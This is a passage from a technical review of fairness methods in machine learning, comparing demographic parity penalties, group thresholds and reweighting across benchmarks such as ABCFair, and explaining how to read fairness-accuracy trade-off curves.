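The penalty weight gave less control in a test on text, where a small network learned to label online comments from the Jigsaw dataset as toxic or not. The network was trained on vectors that BERT, a language model, produced from the comments. Changing the weight affected the ratio of the groups' rates but not the parity gap. This is puzzling because the same two rates determine both measures, but the gap was also noisy. For the unpenalised network, it was 8.2 points by sex, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

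During training, accuracy settled while the fairness gap kept moving, partly because the gap is calculated from fewer people. To address this, Han and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each update) in stages and stop once it is very small, which in their experience gives stable gaps at the end. Stopping at an arbitrary earlier point could make a method look much better or worse than it is.

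Training lasted only 150 steps. If each step used one mini-batch, an image network was trained on at most 19,200 of CelebA's 202,599 photographs, so longer training might give different results. Among nine image networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million parameters, size had no clear relationship to accuracy or fairness, although with the gap penalty the more accurate networks tended to have larger gaps.

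### Hard decisions, scores and better labels

Han and colleagues' benchmark considers only two groups at a time. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods under a wider range of conditions. It measured fairness on both scores and yes-or-no decisions, and it defined groups in three ways: two broad groups, several attributes considered separately, and every combination of those attributes.

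The experiments measure unfairness as the largest relative distance between any group's rate and the overall rate. If the model approves 20% of people overall, a limit of 0.10 requires every group's rate to be between 18% and 22%. For each limit, the results give each method's best performance among the settings that meet it.

The table shows the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions on the ACS public coverage task, which is to predict whether someone has public health insurance. Here the limit applies to sex, age and race separately. The unpenalised network is 78.8% accurate.

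| Limit | Three penalties on scores | Exponentiated gradient | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None met the limit | 49.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.30 | None met the limit | 72.3% | 78.3% |
| 0.50 | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.9% |

Exponentiated gradient is a reweighting method that trains a series of models on weighted examples. The penalties are the prejudice remover and two from Buyl and colleagues' fairret library. None of these penalties met the two stricter limits at any weight that Defrance and colleagues tried. Group thresholds met both, losing 1.3 points of accuracy at the strictest limit. This is another example of the mismatch between mean scores and decisions, on a dataset of more than a million people.

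The ranking of methods reverses when the output is a score. For scores, Defrance and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the favourable label scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The unpenalised network reached 81.2%. One of the fairret penalties matched that figure at every limit on the soft gap, while group thresholds reached only 68% to 70%. The thresholding method returns only yes-or-no decisions, so everyone it approves is tied, which lowers its AUROC. Defrance and colleagues also wrote fairret, so they know how to tune two of the ten methods better than most people would.

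One study found that the prejudice remover and LAFTR also did well on equal opportunity, although neither aims at it. But on the Adult dataset, Liu and colleagues found that four of five parity penalties widened the equal opportunity gap. This is probably because men and women in Adult have very different rates of high income, so equal approval rates force the model to treat high earners of the two sexes differently.

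One test in *ABCFair* uses records of 856 school students, which include both people's guesses about how each student would do and the students' actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained networks on the guesses, which they assume are much more biased than the results. As fairness improved, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

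This experiment supports the argument that parity can correct biased labels, and it uses real data, whereas Rychener and colleagues used a constructed example. But the dataset is small, and with a test set of 200 students, the standard error of accuracy would be about three percentage points.

### Training for fairness against adjusting thresholds

Cruz and Hardt tested whether developers need to change training at all if group thresholds do so well on decisions. They used 11,000 models and six tabular datasets, each covering 49,000 to 2.3 million people. Their fairness target was equalized odds, and on the main datasets they compared four racial groups.

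One difficulty is that fairness methods start from models of different quality. A new method can beat thresholds just because someone applied the thresholds to a weaker model. Cruz and Hardt deal with this by "unprocessing":

1. They train 1,000 models on each dataset, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. For every model, including the fair ones, they find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no fairness limit. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are.
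3. They choose the single model with the highest accuracy after this step.
4. They set new thresholds for that model at each allowed level of unfairness, and compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

On every dataset, the threshold-adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The best underlying model always used gradient-boosted trees, sometimes trained with a fairness method. Adjusting thresholds also has an advantage in training time, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

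The experiment tested equalized odds instead of demographic parity, and none of its fairness methods used a gap penalty on mini-batches. Theory suggests that the result should carry over to parity on tabular data, because the most accurate classifier under either standard applies group-specific thresholds to the true probabilities. Thresholds work well whenever the model's scores are close to those probabilities, and boosted trees usually produce such scores on tabular data.

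Group thresholds may perform differently on photographs. In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests of demographic parity, group thresholds (FairBayes) covered a smaller area on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, than both methods that retrain the network for each trade-off. However, thresholds produced fewer poor models than either of those methods on all four datasets.

Besides the legal objection to group-specific cutoffs, thresholds require each person's group for every decision, which Defrance and colleagues say is often infeasible and raises privacy concerns. A developer who can't deploy thresholds can still use them for comparison, because the validation data already contain each person's group. If a penalised network is much less accurate than a thresholded one with the same hard gap, the difference is the accuracy lost by not being able to use thresholds.

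### The best achievable trade-off

Comparing methods with one another doesn't show whether they are all far from the best possible result. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates that best result without training a fair model. The method requires only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person has the favourable outcome.

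Let $c_i$ be person $i$'s soft label. The best possible classifier approves anyone with $c_i$ above one half, so its expected error rate is the average of the smaller of $c_i$ and $1-c_i$. A parity penalty shifts the best threshold for each group $s$ by $\lambda/(2\pi_s)$, as derived earlier. Sharma and colleagues estimate the group shares $\pi_s$ from part of the data and use the rest to calculate the error rate and gap at those thresholds. They then search for the $\lambda$ that closes the gap, and the error rates and gaps they record along the way form the curve.

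For the lender with 900 applicants in rough bands, the smaller group's threshold falls to 0.4 when $\lambda$ reaches 0.067, which closes the gap. The curve therefore has two points, one with a 12.7% error rate and a gap of 20 percentage points, and one with a 14% error rate and no gap.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the lowest error possible at each fairness gap and compared this limit with several trained methods, averaging over five runs. They used artificial data with known probabilities, and photographs of animals and objects labelled by 50 people, taking the share who chose a label as its probability. For the Adult dataset, they took the probabilities from a logistic regression. A fairret penalty, exponentiated gradient and OxonFair, which adjusts thresholds, all had higher error than the estimated limit at the same gap. MIFPO sometimes fell below the limit on demographic parity, but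 it optimises a different lower bound that may be impossible for any classifier to reach.

The experiments show the shortfall in plotted curves but don't give a number for it. The plots suggest that some methods miss the lowest possible error even with no fairness requirement, so part of the shortfall is ordinary prediction error. A developer can separate that part from the rest by comparing the shortfall at the unpenalised end of the curve with the shortfall near parity.

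The estimate depends on the accuracy of its soft labels. If the logistic regression gives a probability of 0.95 to people of whom only 85% succeed, the estimate assumes 5% error for them when the true minimum is 15%, and every real model appears to fall short of the limit. This makes the Adult result weaker than the result on artificial data. The estimated limit also assumes a classifier that knows each person's group, so a network without that attribute may be unable to reach it however well it trains.

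### Predicting numbers instead of decisions

Parity also applies to models that predict a quantity, such as a salary or an insurance price. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) aim for equal average predictions when the sensitive attributes are continuous, such as the percentages of different ethnic and age groups in a town. With ten such percentages, almost every town has its own combination, so there are no groups to average over.

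One method penalises how much the average prediction varies with the attributes. For two groups with shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ and a soft gap of $\Delta$, this variance equals $\pi_1\pi_0\Delta^2$, a rescaled version of the usual squared penalty. For continuous attributes, the method trains a second network to predict the main model's output from the attributes alone, and penalises the variance of the second network's outputs.

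The second network's target changes whenever the main model does, which complicates training. Petrulionyte and colleagues offer two ways to calculate the gradient. FBO uses a formula that pushes each prediction according to how far the average for people with the same attributes is from the overall average. ITD differentiates through several training steps of the second network. Both methods use one part of the training data to fit the second network and another to measure accuracy.

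One set of experiments tested ITD and FBO on 21 tabular datasets with 11 random seeds each, for a total of 231 runs. Each dataset had a tight, a medium and a loose limit on the variance. In each run, the winner was the method with the lowest test error among those that met the limit on validation data. ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tight and loose limits, but a method that smooths predictions over similar attribute values narrowly beat FBO at the medium limit.

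The new methods won even though they used only part of the labelled data for accuracy, while their competitors used all of it. But a win count does not measure the size of the advantage, and the win rates varied noticeably between seeds. Petrulionyte and colleagues also constructed the sensitive attributes from columns that were related to the target and easy to predict from the other columns. They describe the datasets as a stress test and do not claim that these columns are socially sensitive.

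A smaller test used real demographic data on 1,994 US communities to predict violent crime. FBO, ITD and HSIC had the lowest error over most of the range. A penalty on linear dependence gave the smallest variance but much larger errors. When the limits were loose, all the methods were about equally accurate. In an artificial test where the average prediction depended non-linearly on the attribute, the linear penalty and the version of HSIC in this study did not detect the dependence, while FBO came close to the best possible curve.

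### How to read a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve should include the unpenalised model and a model that gives every input the same answer, because the two show how much room there is to trade accuracy for fairness. It also helps to include several unpenalised models with different settings. Cruz and Hardt note that ordinary settings such as the learning rate can change fairness a lot, so a gain attributed to the penalty may be one that tuning alone would have produced.

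A stricter comparison is to replace predictions at random. An earlier benchmark called Fairea, which Defrance and colleagues describe as a baseline for the worst possible trade-off, flips a model's outcomes at random. The naive baseline in the FERMI tests is easy to calculate. If the model has accuracy $A$ and gap $g$, and a constant "no" has accuracy $A_0$, replacing a random fraction $r$ of the predictions with "no" gives

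$$\text{accuracy}=(1-r)A+rA_0,\qquad \text{gap}=(1-r)g .$$

On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, replacing a random 10% of the model's predictions with a constant answer lowers accuracy from 85.4% to 84.3% and the demographic parity gap from 16.7 to 15.0 points. If accuracy is plotted against the gap, varying the share replaced gives a straight line from the unpenalised model to the constant answer. A penalty whose curve lies on or below that line does no better than random replacement.

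Changing the random seed affects the demographic parity gap more than it affects accuracy. If two methods each have five independent runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.63 times the standard deviation across runs. For the gap by sex on COMPAS, that is 1.6 points, so a difference of less than about three points could easily be chance. On Adult, a difference of one point is informative. The standard error shrinks if both methods use the same data splits.

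How unfair a network looks also depends on which gap is plotted. Han and colleagues report both the hard gap and the average size of the gap in approval rates over all possible thresholds. For COMPAS by sex, the hard gap at the usual threshold was 13.4 points, but the average was 5.8. The soft gap, which is the difference in mean scores, can't exceed that average, so plotting it would make the same unpenalised network look less than half as unfair.

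A fairness-accuracy curve is too optimistic if a paper picks its best points from the test results, and methods with more settings benefit most. Petrulionyte and colleagues avoided this by choosing each method's settings on validation data and looking at the test results only afterwards. A single area score can also mislead. In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests, the retraining method FairBiNN had the largest area on two datasets but produced poor models at some of its settings.

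Finally, a fairness-accuracy curve describes only data like the test set. Suppose a lender's model approves only applicants with a guarantor, who make up 20% of each group, so its gap is zero. If that share rises to 30% in one group, the gap becomes 10 points. Cruz and Hardt cite research suggesting that fairness constraints can help a model generalise when the data shift, but a model that stays accurate can still lose parity, so the lender has to measure the gap again on recent applicants.

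### The accuracy cost of each point

The accuracy lost per point of gap closed is a rough measure of the trade-off between accuracy and parity. Han and colleagues plot their penalised results relative to the unpenalised network, so their plots do not give this ratio for each dataset, but Liu and colleagues' results for the mean-difference penalty do. The table compares Liu and colleagues' ratios with those for random replacement, using the label shares from Han and colleagues' benchmark.

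| Data | Accuracy lost per point, penalty | Accuracy lost per point, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Adult, race | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| ACSIncome, race | About 0 | 2.22 |

The demographic parity penalty did far better than random replacement in every experiment, and on ACSIncome it barely reduced accuracy. A model that is given each person's group can close the gap by one point by changing the decisions for 1% of the smaller group, and each change adds at most one mistake. The accuracy lost per point of gap closed therefore does not have to exceed the smaller group's share of the data, which in Adult is 0.32 for sex and 0.10 for race. The penalty's loss was below both limits.

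About 19% of the defendants in COMPAS are women. A developer with access to sex could therefore reduce the demographic parity gap by arbitrarily changing decisions about women, and accuracy would fall by at most 0.19 points for each point of reduction. With the penalty, it fell by 0.36 points, nearly twice as much. The penalised network had no access to sex and only 6,172 records to learn from.

The average accuracy lost per point of gap closed also hides how that loss changes along the curve. At the best group thresholds derived earlier, changing the next decision adds exactly as much expected error as it removes in penalty, so closing the next point of the gap lowers accuracy by $\lambda$ points. Since $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises until the gap closes, closing the first points barely lowers accuracy, and closing the last ones lowers it the most.

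Near parity, trained networks can do much worse than this. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult dataset, adversarial training at first lowered accuracy by about 0.06 points for each point it removed from the demographic parity gap. After the tenfold increase in the adversary's weight, each further point removed lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.
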